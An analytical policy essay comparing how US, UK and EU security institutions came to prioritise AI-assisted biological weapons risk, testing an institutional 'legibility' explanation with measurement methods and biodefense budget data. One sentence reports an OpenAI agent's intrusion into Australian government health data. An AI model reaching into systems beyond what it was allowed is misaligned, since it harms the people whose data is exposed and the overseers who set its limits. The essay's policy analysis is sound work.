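# How US, UK and EU security institutions took up the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons

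## The explanation being tested and the terms it needs

AI biological risk is the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone make or use a biological weapon. Between 2022 and 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union came to place it at or near the top of their lists of dangers from advanced AI. The Trump administration warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens. A year later the administration announced an interagency group to monitor the field where AI and biology meet, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and gave chemical and biological weapons as its first example of the dangers it had in mind. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary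 way for AI developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks under the code, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

This agreement is odd because the three differ so much in biodefense apparatus, meaning the agencies, laboratories, budgets and laws a government has for dealing with biological threats. The US apparatus is far larger than the UK's, and the EU's central institutions have little of their own.

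According to the legibility explanation, governments took up this risk ahead of others that worry AI researchers because existing bodies could recognise it, take responsibility for it and test for it. The similar attention it received from all three governments seems to count against this explanation. If older institutions drive attention, governments with unequal institutions should give the risk unequal attention. Similar outcomes look more like the result of something the three governments share, such as the same AI companies and the same worried experts. The explanation is therefore worth testing only if it is stated in a form that evidence could disprove.

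### How a model might help someone misuse biology

The older official view was that biological terrorism is hard. *Chemical, Biological and Radiological (CBR) attacks* (2020), guidance since withdrawn by Britain's National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO), told businesses and the public that such attacks are difficult to carry out effectively and often need specialist expertise, and that explosives are easier to get and more reliable. The worry is that AI could make biological terrorism easier. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the near-term danger that a model can help a novice search the literature, reason through a method and work out what went wrong, replacing some of a trained biologist's experience. The report still considers laboratories, equipment and skilled staff to be obstacles, but weakening ones.

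Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous knowledge, because much of it is also useful. According to *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data and do narrower work, such as designing proteins. One of them, Evo 2, released in February 2025, works on genetic sequences and has 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), fewer than the leading general-purpose models. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drew the usual distinction between the risks of the two kinds of model. She wrote in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that language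 models mostly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, while some biological models could also make the worst possible weapon worse. Experts at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 similarly said that general-purpose models lower barriers and biological design tools raise the ceiling, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

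Policy analysts still tend to treat language models and biological models separately. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives each its own part of the chapter on prevention. But the distinction is becoming less clear. Hopkins noted that language models can now operate biological models directly, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that this could reduce the expertise a person needs to use advanced biological tools. The distinction matters for comparing governments because their rules and tests do not cover the two kinds of model equally. The EU's code, for instance, applies only to general-purpose models.

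Accidents are a separate risk from deliberate misuse. A laboratory that AI has made faster and busier may leak something harmful unintentionally. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research institute GovAI, observes that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on misuse and argues for more attention to accidents.

### Uplift, and how much of it anyone has shown

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what they could get from other sources, such as the internet, so a model that only repeats what is in a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

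Early measurements found that access to a language model made little difference. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk charity, summarised two of them in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI found that access to GPT-4 made answers to biological-threat questions slightly more accurate and complete, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

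The companies' own findings changed in 2025. OpenAI concluded in April that its models were approaching its "high risk" level, according to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In trials Anthropic published in May, Claude Opus 4 raised people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards. These exercises graded answers and plans on paper, so they don't show how much of the gain would carry over to a laboratory. Participants at the Washington roundtable thought the gap between paper and laboratory was hard to close, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people seldom write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagreed, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give tacit knowledge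 far too much weight. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

There is now also some evidence of people seeking such help from AI. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These attempts do not show that AI provided uplift, but they make the question less hypothetical.

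CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) recorded that warnings had reached Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of the leading AI companies by August 2024, when the only well-known measurements still showed little or no uplift. Official concern ran ahead of the published evidence. Governments may have been extrapolating sensibly from fast progress, or may have had secret evidence. Or, as the legibility explanation holds, they may have reacted quickly because the risk was of a familiar kind.

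### Legibility in three steps

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who called it a central problem of statecraft in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' land, wealth or even names, so officials replaced local customs with standard systems (surnames, land registers, uniform weights) that a central office could record and monitor. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applied the term to AI, calling a safety problem legible if it is "obvious or understandable" to company leaders and policymakers. Problems that are obscure to those people also tend to be obscure to researchers and funders, so they are neglected.

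Legibility here means how easily an institution can recognise a risk with the categories, experts and tools it already has. The officials Scott describes had to create their categories, but the claim here is that institutions already had categories that fitted AI biological risk.

People can recognise a danger without acting on it. Several of Wei Dai's readers raised this objection, and one noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a notorious public failure by the company's chatbot, Grok. The explanation therefore needs three steps, and it can fail at any of them.

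The first step is recognition, which means that officials have a category for the risk and experts who understand it. This step looks easy in all three places. The European Commission was writing CBRN policy in 2009, and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the *EU CBRNe Glossary* in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The British guidance of 2020 had already named specialist expertise as the obstacle, so an official who understood it could easily see why an AI system that supplies expertise might matter.

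Ownership comes second, meaning that some body accepts the risk as its job and has people who answer for it. Size may not help here, because a country can have many bodies that could take on the risk without any of them doing so. The Federation of American Scientists reported that participants saw responsibility in the United States as split among agencies, and blamed slow progress partly on the lack of anyone to champion the issue. Chaudhry asked whether arms-export authorities, the people who oversee software or the health department should regulate an AI that can design DNA. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national-security outlet, similarly described modern biodefense as fragmented institutions with narrow mandates.

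The third step is that the owner has tools to act on the risk, such as testing a model, screening a purchase or fining a company. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements are voluntary. The Belfer Center report criticizes American policy for leaving most safeguards on leading models to the companies' own restraint.

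### Readiness and prominence

Institutional readiness is how much relevant mandate, money, staff, secret knowledge and legal power a government had before 2022. Policy prominence is how high a risk ranks against other AI risks in a government's documents, spending, staffing and law.

The definitions of readiness and prominence both include money and staff, which risks circular reasoning. If a government hired biologists to test AI models, both measures would rise, and they would correlate because they counted the same hires. The 2022 cut-off is meant to prevent this. Anything a government built afterwards in response to AI counts only towards prominence.

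The order in which a source lists risks is not a reliable measure of their prominence. CSET's account of the EU code lists CBRN threats first among four risks, while the Joint Research Centre lists the same four with cyber offence first.

### Five predictions

If the legibility explanation is right, five things should hold.

1. Order. The three governments should rank the same way on prominence as on readiness, which on a rough first look means the United States, then the United Kingdom, then the EU. A government with low readiness and high prominence would count against this, and so would a tie among all three. A match would be fairly weak support, since three governments can stand in only six orders and pure luck would produce the right one a sixth of the time.

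2. Timing. Existing biodefense bodies should move first, before new AI bodies do, and earliest where they are strongest. The prediction fails if the trail starts elsewhere, say with AI companies or a newly founded institute, and the biodefense agencies join later. CNAS's mention of company chiefs raising the alarm points that way, although it does not settle who moved first. Defence laboratories do much of their work in secret, so a late public statement need not mean a late start.

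3. Form. Governments should handle the risk with tools that biodefense bodies already own. The thought behind this is an old one in the study of organisations: Cohen, March and Olsen, in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a 1972 paper, described organisations as holding "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate, and Hopkins counted it among the main biosecurity measures in the US AI Action Plan. If governments relied mostly on instruments that no biodefense body had, such as safety duties on software companies, that would count against the prediction. Tests of AI models are a harder case, because one could see them either as a new invention or as an old threat assessment with a new object. Who designs and runs them should decide it. A good fit would not make the inherited tools the right ones, either;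 the Federation of American Scientists warned against importing one-size-fits-all methods from the control of weapons of mass destruction.

4. Contrast. AI risks that lack such an owner should get less attention. This is Wei Dai's neglect of illegible problems, turned into a claim about governments. An ownerless risk that stands as high as biological weapons would count against it, and the EU code may already contain one, since loss of control over AI systems is among its four compulsory risks and no ministry has ever had that as its job. The prediction can fail from the other side as well, if risks with established owners go neglected. According to a commentary in TIME, AI safety systems watch so closely for pandemics that they miss chemical and explosive threats. Those threats have official owners; the EU glossary covers explosives alongside biological agents. Laboratory accidents, which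 also have long-standing regulators, are the neglected side of GovAI's comparison. If all of these have owners and only one gets the attention, then the scale of the possible harm may be doing work that the explanation credits to institutions.

5. Change. Prominence should fall where the apparatus shrinks. The United States offers a possible test, because the Trump administration proposed budget cuts for CAISI and its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that these threatened government expertise. It is an imperfect one. A proposed cut is not yet a cut, and CAISI tests AI of many kinds, so losses at the older biodefense agencies would tell more. If those agencies lost staff and money for several years while AI biological risk kept its place or rose, the prediction would be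 wrong.

### Two states and a union

The comparison is uneven because the EU is a union of 27 states. Under its treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the central institutions act on such matters within limits the members have set. For example, the European Commission's CBRN policy followed December 2007 conclusions in which the Council, which represents the member governments, invited the Commission to continue its work.

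If we count only what Brussels controls, the EU's readiness excludes French and German defence laboratories. Counting national laboratories would raise the EU's score a good deal, but the officials who supervise AI companies under the AI Act do not command those laboratories. Neither choice makes the EU fully comparable with the US or UK. This problem weakens the first prediction most, because the EU's expected last place depends partly on where Europeans have chosen to keep their security powers.

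## How to measure the prominence of a risk in policy

A government can show concern about a risk by putting it high on a list, mentioning it often, spending money on it, hiring people to work on it, imposing legal duties or acting early. These six signs of prominence sometimes conflict, and each can mislead.

### Six indicators

Whether a risk appears on a short official list is better evidence of its prominence than its rank there. Rank is the easiest indicator to read. It shows what officials put first when they have to choose, and it means most when the list is short. But the order can be arbitrary, as the differing accounts of the EU code showed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a pre-Budget release, refers to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" but then lists biosecurity first among the government's security investments.

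The share of mentions measures how much of a government's discussion of AI risk concerns biology. Unlike a list of risks, it can distinguish a risk that gets one word from one that gets three pages. But it is the easiest indicator to inflate, because a press officer can add a line about bioweapons even if the government does nothing about them.

Money is better evidence of commitment, since a pound spent on biosecurity cannot go to something else. The Treasury release announced £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, and £60 million and £70 million for two cyber-defence projects. Biosecurity therefore receives 40% of the £415 million total, but its share depends on what one includes. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at £600 million, which lowers the share to 27.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200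 million in free use of their models. Adding that amount to both the biosecurity figure and the £415 million total raises the share to 59%, although the companies' contribution reflects their own priorities more than the government's.

The 40% is the share for biosecurity in general, and the share for AI biological risk could be a good deal lower. About £65 million of the biosecurity funding is for surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak. The other £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab's remit covers a wide range of biological risks, only some of them due to AI. On the other hand, part of AISI's £120 million will probably pay for biological tests.

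Staff numbers show whether anyone works on the risk from day to day, and a team of biologists is hard to assemble just for appearances. But people who test AI models often work on several risks, so whoever counts them has to decide how to divide their time between those risks. Outsiders also cannot count secret posts. Government bodies borrow staff from each other, so adding up their headcounts could count some people twice. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new centre at Britain's domestic security service draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

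Binding duties, which a company or agency must meet or face a penalty, show that a government will impose burdens on others to reduce a risk. They are difficult to count because a broad duty can cover biology without naming it. The EU's voluntary code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the binding duties are in the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. A researcher who counts only the Act and one who also counts the code could disagree about whether the EU has a binding duty on biological risk.

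The date of first action directly tests the prediction that older biodefense bodies would move first, but "action" could mean a speech, a test, a bill or a law. In the United States, the choice can shift the date by almost two years. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that several AI measures took over a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. Its dataset begins in 2020, so it omits any action taken in 2019 or earlier.

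Money, staff and duties deserve the most weight because they require a government to give something up. But words are far easier to count, so they need the most careful rules.

### Counting mentions

The formula for the share of mentions is simple:

*share of biological risk = mentions of AI biological risk ÷ mentions of all named AI risks*

The hard part is deciding what to count. A mention could be a word, a sentence or a whole document that touches on the subject. The coder must decide whether job losses and biased hiring software belong among the "named AI risks" in the denominator, and whether an organisation's name, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, counts as a mention of a risk. A reference to a new vaccine laboratory might count as a mention of biological risk, or only of biology. Hung and colleagues count a document only if it addresses the risk itself. Under this fairly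 strict rule, a text that describes a system of oversight does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how the oversight might fail.

To check that the rules work, researchers have two people code the same text separately and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters the coders, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

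*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two coders read 100 passages and mark the ones about biological risk. Both mark the same 2 passages, and each marks 4 that the other leaves out. They therefore agree on 92 passages, the 2 they both marked and the 90 that neither did. Because each coder marked 6 of the 100, the agreement expected by chance is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.887. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which is poor even though the coders agreed on 92% of the passages.

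Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh when one answer is much more common than the other. They prefer alternatives such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.91 for the same 100 passages. For a rare subject like biological weapons, kappa is the more useful warning. The coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 passages that at least one of them marked as biological.

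### What the existing datasets offer

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is the closest thing to a ready-made source. Researchers at CSET and Purdue University launched it in July 2024. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe it as a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that address AI "directly and substantively". Annotators split very large laws, such as the annual US defence act, into separate entries. They decide which of 77 codes apply to each entry, including codes for the harms it addresses and the penalties it sets, and a second person checks the result. In a trial on 21 documents, agreement between separate teams averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, with individual codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. As the example above shows, a high AC1 for a rare code can hide a lot of disagreement about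 where it applies.

AGORA's annotators code only a document's operative text, so they do not count a warning about bioweapons in a bill's introductory findings. The archive also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This omission keeps the project manageable but makes it harder to test the legibility explanation, which predicts that governments will use tools they already had. A government that handled AI biological risk entirely through its old controls on pathogens would hardly appear in AGORA.

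Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since used an AI model to classify AGORA's documents by the 24 types of AI risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began with more than 950 documents, and the collection has since passed 1,000. The team chose the model, according to CSET, by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a collection of this size.

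The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that most of the documents are American and that the model tends to overstate coverage in texts that use governance language. "Governance failure" was among the most covered risks in the results, but the initiative's *AI Governance Map* advises against using that finding because the model does not identify the category reliably enough.

The analysis by Hung and colleagues uses the American part of this collection, 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Biological weapons have no category of their own. They come under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which 112 of the documents mention, or 16%. That puts the category tenth out of 24. Adding up the figures for every category gives 2,628 mentions, so its share is:

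*112 ÷ 2,628 = 4.3%*

This is almost exactly average, since 2,628 mentions across 24 categories come to about 110 each. Excluding the 267 mentions in the unreliable "governance failure" category raises the share only to 4.7%. The most common category, the security of AI systems themselves, appears in 332 documents.

These numbers seem inconsistent with the idea that the US government treats AI-assisted bioweapons as a leading danger. Part of the reason is that the collection covers AI policy of every kind and gives each document equal weight, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. One of the 684 documents is a section of a bill about a weather-service fellowship for water research, and it counts as much as an executive order on AI would.

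The concern about bioweapons is mostly about the most capable models, so a narrower comparison may be fairer. It could include only the weapons and cyberattack category (112 documents), AI with dangerous capabilities (123), AI pursuing its own goals (38) and risks from many AI systems interacting (9). The share would then be 112 ÷ 282, or 40%. The same 112 documents can therefore be 4% or 40% of the total, depending on which risks the analyst includes.

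Of the 112 documents that mention weapons or cyberattacks, 48 (43%) set out specific measures in some detail, the third-highest proportion of any category. Of the 38 that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 10 (26%) do so.

The category still calls for caution because it combines bioweapons with cyberattacks, which could account for most of it. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes weapons development, so the same passage about bioweapons could count in both categories. The study's appendix also puts the definitions of the weapons and fraud categories beside each other's labels, probably because of a slip in preparing the table. If the labels themselves were the wrong way round, the weapons category would have 160 mentions and a share of 6.1%.

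The study gives some support to the legibility explanation. Hung and colleagues observe that risks which fit established regulatory categories, such as loss of privacy, tend to get wider and more practical treatment, while gaps tend to appear where nobody is clearly responsible. This is their interpretation of the pattern, and they did not measure which institutions existed beforehand. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that scores AI policies on their coverage of different risks, also concludes that coverage clusters where institutions already have capabilities. But its scores fit that conclusion badly. Alignment and control has the highest average, 1.04, ahead of security and conflict at 0.73, although governments had few if any older institutions for keeping AI systems under control.

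### Documents that do different jobs

Comparing governments is also difficult because their statements differ in legal force. An American executive order instructs federal agencies, while an EU regulation binds companies across the member states. A British minister's speech binds nobody, though it may signal what the government will do next. In an October 2026 speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. A dataset of laws and regulations would omit this speech, while a count of words would treat it the same as a regulation backed by fines.

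Public documents probably understate American attention to the risk more than they understate the EU's. Hung and colleagues note that some national-security documents may be classified and therefore missing from the data. This gap is likely to be widest for the US, which has the largest defence and intelligence agencies.

The label "CBRN" also makes prominence hard to measure, because an official who uses it may be thinking mainly of nerve agents or radioactive material. It is best to calculate two shares, a high one that counts every CBRN mention as biological and a low one that counts only mentions of biology by name. If the two are far apart, the document cannot show how prominent biological risk is.

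### Twelve days in October 2026

Britain illustrates how much the measure depends on the choice of document. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a release to accompany Narayan's speech. Its main subjects were cyberattack and loss of control. The government said it would use advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, after two pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand. It would also consider stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. In the passages that set out these plans, the word "cyber" occurs 12 times and no word for biology occurs, so biology's share of the two is 0 ÷ 12, or zero.

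*Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) also reported a speech about cyber defences and autonomous systems. Someone who read only this press report might reasonably but wrongly conclude that Britain had lost interest in AI biological risk.

Yet the next day the head of MI5 named bioweapons as the misuse of AI that worried him most, as Constantin reported, and on 24 October the Treasury announced its £165 million for biosecurity. In the Treasury release, up to the end of its list of security investments, words for biology (such as "biological", "biosecurity" and "pathogens") occur 10 times and "cyber" 8 times, so biology's share is now 10 ÷ 18, or 56%.

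Even this lead depends on whether we count words that appear in names and titles. Three of the biological words are in the names of the new laboratory and the programme it belongs to, and one "cyber" is in the name of a new cyber-defence project. Without those names, biology and cyber have 7 mentions each. Excluding names and titles from the earlier release reduces its mentions of "cyber" from 12 to 7, because the other five are in the titles of a bill, a minister and an agency. If we include names and titles and combine the two releases, biology has 10 of the 30 mentions, or 33%.

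British priorities probably did not change this much in twelve days. The National Cyber Security Centre was one of the bodies behind the 12 October release, ministers had a cyber bill to promote, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australian government health data was in the news. The Treasury, by contrast, had a new biosecurity laboratory to announce. To avoid being misled, researchers can choose the documents before reading them, for example by taking every AI release from the same departments over a full year.

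### The same rule for three governments

The simplest way to compare the three governments is to count each named AI risk once per document, however often it comes up, and divide the number of biological risks by the total. The EU's code has four compulsory risks, including CBRN, so it scores 1 ÷ 4. The Treasury release names cyberattack, biological threats and the loss of jobs to AI, so it scores 1 ÷ 3 (or 1 ÷ 4 if the coder treats dependence on foreign technology as an AI risk). The 12 October release names cyberattack and loss of control, so it scores 0 ÷ 2.

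Hung and colleagues follow the same rule, since each document adds only one to the total for any risk it covers. But their American figure combines hundreds of documents rather than scoring a single flagship document.

| Jurisdiction and text | Biological risk ÷ all named risks | Share | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 684 federal documents | 112 ÷ 2,628 | 4.3% | Includes cyberattacks and all weapons |
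| UK: release of 12 October 2026 | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% | Mainly about cyber defence |
| UK: release of 24 October 2026 | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% | Announces a biosecurity programme |
| EU: Code of Practice | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% | Counts all CBRN threats as biological |

The table puts Britain first if one uses the later release and last if one uses the earlier one. Neither order matches the rough order of readiness, in which the United States leads and the EU comes last. The mismatch is weak evidence against the legibility explanation, because the British and EU texts are hand-picked and the American ones are not. The average document in the American collection covers about 3.8 risks (2,628 ÷ 684), so a typical one that included weapons would score roughly 26%, almost the same as the EU code. The American share is low mainly because most of the documents are about something else.

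The choice of text also affects the score within the EU. The European Commission's published questions and answers about the code do not mention any specific risk, so the same rule gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Comparing risks within one government's documents is safer than comparing percentages between governments, because both risks then come from the same kind of text and are coded by the same rules. In the American collection, the category that includes bioweapons has about three times as many mentions as AI pursuing its own goals (112 against 38). The EU code requires developers to assess both CBRN threats and loss of control, so the two risks are equally prominent there.

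## The biodefense institutions each government had before 2022

The US government put about $12 billion into biodefense in the 2022 financial year, which began in October 2021. The British government described its own spending in 2018 only as hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the EU's disease agency had €96 million for 2022. These figures cover different things, so they don't give a reliable ranking. Spending is also a poor guide to readiness for AI-assisted biological weapons. Testing a chatbot, for example, could benefit greatly from a small, inexpensive team that understands weapons programmes, but not from a costly vaccine stockpile. Readiness also depends on mandate, staff, secret knowledge and legal power.

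### American biodefense after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI later alleged that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at USAMRIID, the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reported that the attacks led to a huge increase in biodefense funding, which critics thought had done more harm than good.

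By April 2008 the US government had spent or allocated nearly $50 billion on biodefense across 11 departments and agencies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). The main purpose was to develop and buy vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures.

The best official total for the eve of the AI debate comes from the White House's budget office. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives $12.06 billion for the 2022 financial year, spread over 16 departments and agencies. The total leaves out classified spending and the emergency money for COVID-19. Four departments matter most here:

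- Health and Human Services (HHS) had $8.2 billion, or 68% of the total. It pays for medical research, disease surveillance and the national stockpile of drugs and vaccines.
- Defense had $1.3 billion. It runs USAMRIID, which develops protection for soldiers against dangerous pathogens.
- Homeland Security had $429 million. Its laboratory at Fort Detrick studies what particular pathogens could do in an attack and helps the FBI to trace where they came from.
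- Energy had only $51 million. But it owns Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the national laboratories behind the country's nuclear weapons, which also do biological research. They have staff with security clearances and some of the world's largest computers, so the budget line probably understates how useful the department could be for a problem about AI.

Little of the $12 billion was for biological weapons alone. Sell and Watson (2013) found that only 12% ($835 million) of the proposed $6.69 billion civilian biodefense budget for 2014 was for programmes with no other purpose. The same share of the 2022 total would be about $1.5 billion, but this is a rough guess because the later total includes military programmes and was increased by the pandemic.

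The Office of Management and Budget also sorted the $11.3 billion that the president requested for 2023 by function. Preparedness accounted for $5.9 billion, threat awareness for $200 million and prevention for $264 million. The last two, about 4% of the total, are the functions closest to assessing whether an AI model could help an attacker. Their true share could be higher, since the office could not categorise $2.9 billion.

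The United States probably also had the most secret knowledge about biological weapons, though outsiders cannot measure this advantage. It ran an offensive biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and its defence laboratories have studied the threat since.

American officials could compel some private organisations to act. After the anthrax letters, Congress required laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put government contracts first, and lets officials demand information from industry. The pathogen rules apply to physical samples, so a company that trained a language model on published research about those pathogens would not have had to register under them.

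### The complaint that nobody is in charge

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called since March 2011 for permanent leaders with enough time, authority and money to run US biodefense as a whole. In September 2018 the first Trump administration issued a national biodefense strategy and set up a steering committee of eight agencies, chaired by the health secretary.

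GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) found that this had not solved the problem. Officials at the eight agencies were unsure how the committee would make decisions, especially decisions to move resources between agencies. No document set out who would make such decisions or enforce them. Chris Currie, who led GAO's work on homeland security, said of the agencies that "none of them can really tell each other what to do", according to Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*.

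The strategy was also short of staff and money. HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds* reported that some agencies could not provide a full-time representative for the team meant to coordinate the strategy, and that HHS asked for $5 million to administer it in 2020 but did not get the money. The Department of Energy, which has weapons laboratories, was not one of the committee's original eight members, but it had accepted an invitation to join by January 2020.

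Bartels and Brookes (2020) made the same complaint as the auditors in *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation. They argued that unclear accountability was hindering the strategy just when the pandemic made it most necessary.

GAO assessed the strategy early in its implementation, and HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. But progress seems to have been slow. Three years later, the Office of Management and Budget still described the categories in its biodefense report as dated and overlapping, and acknowledged that they did not match how agencies draw up their budgets.

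The United States split biodefense among 16 departments and agencies. This made it harder to decide which should be responsible for the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons, but it may also have made it more likely that one would volunteer.

### Porton Down and the British agencies

Britain's main centre of expertise on biological weapons is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence with laboratories at Porton Down in Wiltshire. According to Dstl's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021-2022* (2022), it had the equivalent of 4,456 full-time staff on average that year and an income of £876 million.

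These figures overstate the size of British biodefense, because Dstl also works on satellites, explosives, cyber-defence and much else. Defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons is one of its 22 "capabilities". The 22 are surely not the same size, but an equal split would have given this one about 200 people and £40 million. Porton Down's history suggests that the real figures were higher.

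Civilian agencies covered natural disease. Public Health England, which also had laboratories at Porton Down, had a planned budget of £1.08 billion for 2019–20, although much of its work was on problems such as smoking and obesity. The government announced in August 2020 that it would abolish the agency, and the new UK Health Security Agency took over its work on infectious disease in 2021. The Animal and Plant Health Agency deals with outbreaks on farms and in forests.

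The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) was the first to bring together the government's work on biological risks. It made the Home Office responsible for protection against terrorist use of a biological weapon, and the Ministry of Defence, with Dstl's support, responsible for assessing which adversaries might use one. That assessment depends on intelligence. Like the United States, Britain had once run an offensive biological weapons programme, which it gave up in the 1950s.

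British officials had also considered part of the AI problem before it arrived. Their strategy judged a biological attack unlikely, but warned that technology and the spread of scientific knowledge online could give more people access to the necessary tools. It added that the "dark web", the hidden part of the internet, was making expertise easier to obtain. Like the 2020 guidance for businesses, these warnings support the recognition step of the legibility explanation. However, they were a few sentences in a document mostly about disease outbreaks, and they are easier to notice in hindsight.

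Britain also had legal powers over laboratories. The Health and Safety Executive inspects those that work with pathogens and enforces safety law in them, and a 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to notify the government if they hold certain dangerous pathogens. As in the United States, these powers did not cover software.

Coordination was poor. The strategy acknowledged that past efforts had not always worked well together, and it created a board with representatives from 13 departments and agencies and the devolved governments. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security* (2020) found that the board had met only twice in more than two years, although a working group under it had met about 12 times. The board was supposed to report to a sub-committee of the National Security Council that no longer existed. According to the record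 of a UK Parliament committee hearing, the sub-committee disappeared in July 2019 because the government needed the capacity for Brexit.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reported a "striking absence" of strategic leadership. One witness, Major General Jonathan Shaw, compared Whitehall to a Polo mint, with a hole in the middle. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* explains that the health, animal and defence agencies worked together, but that the government moved to formalise this only after its 2025 National Security Strategy. All three agencies are now partners in the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026.

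### The EU's small centre and its members' laboratories

The EU's central institutions had people who knew about disease, policing and nuclear material, but no laboratory that specialised in biological weapons.

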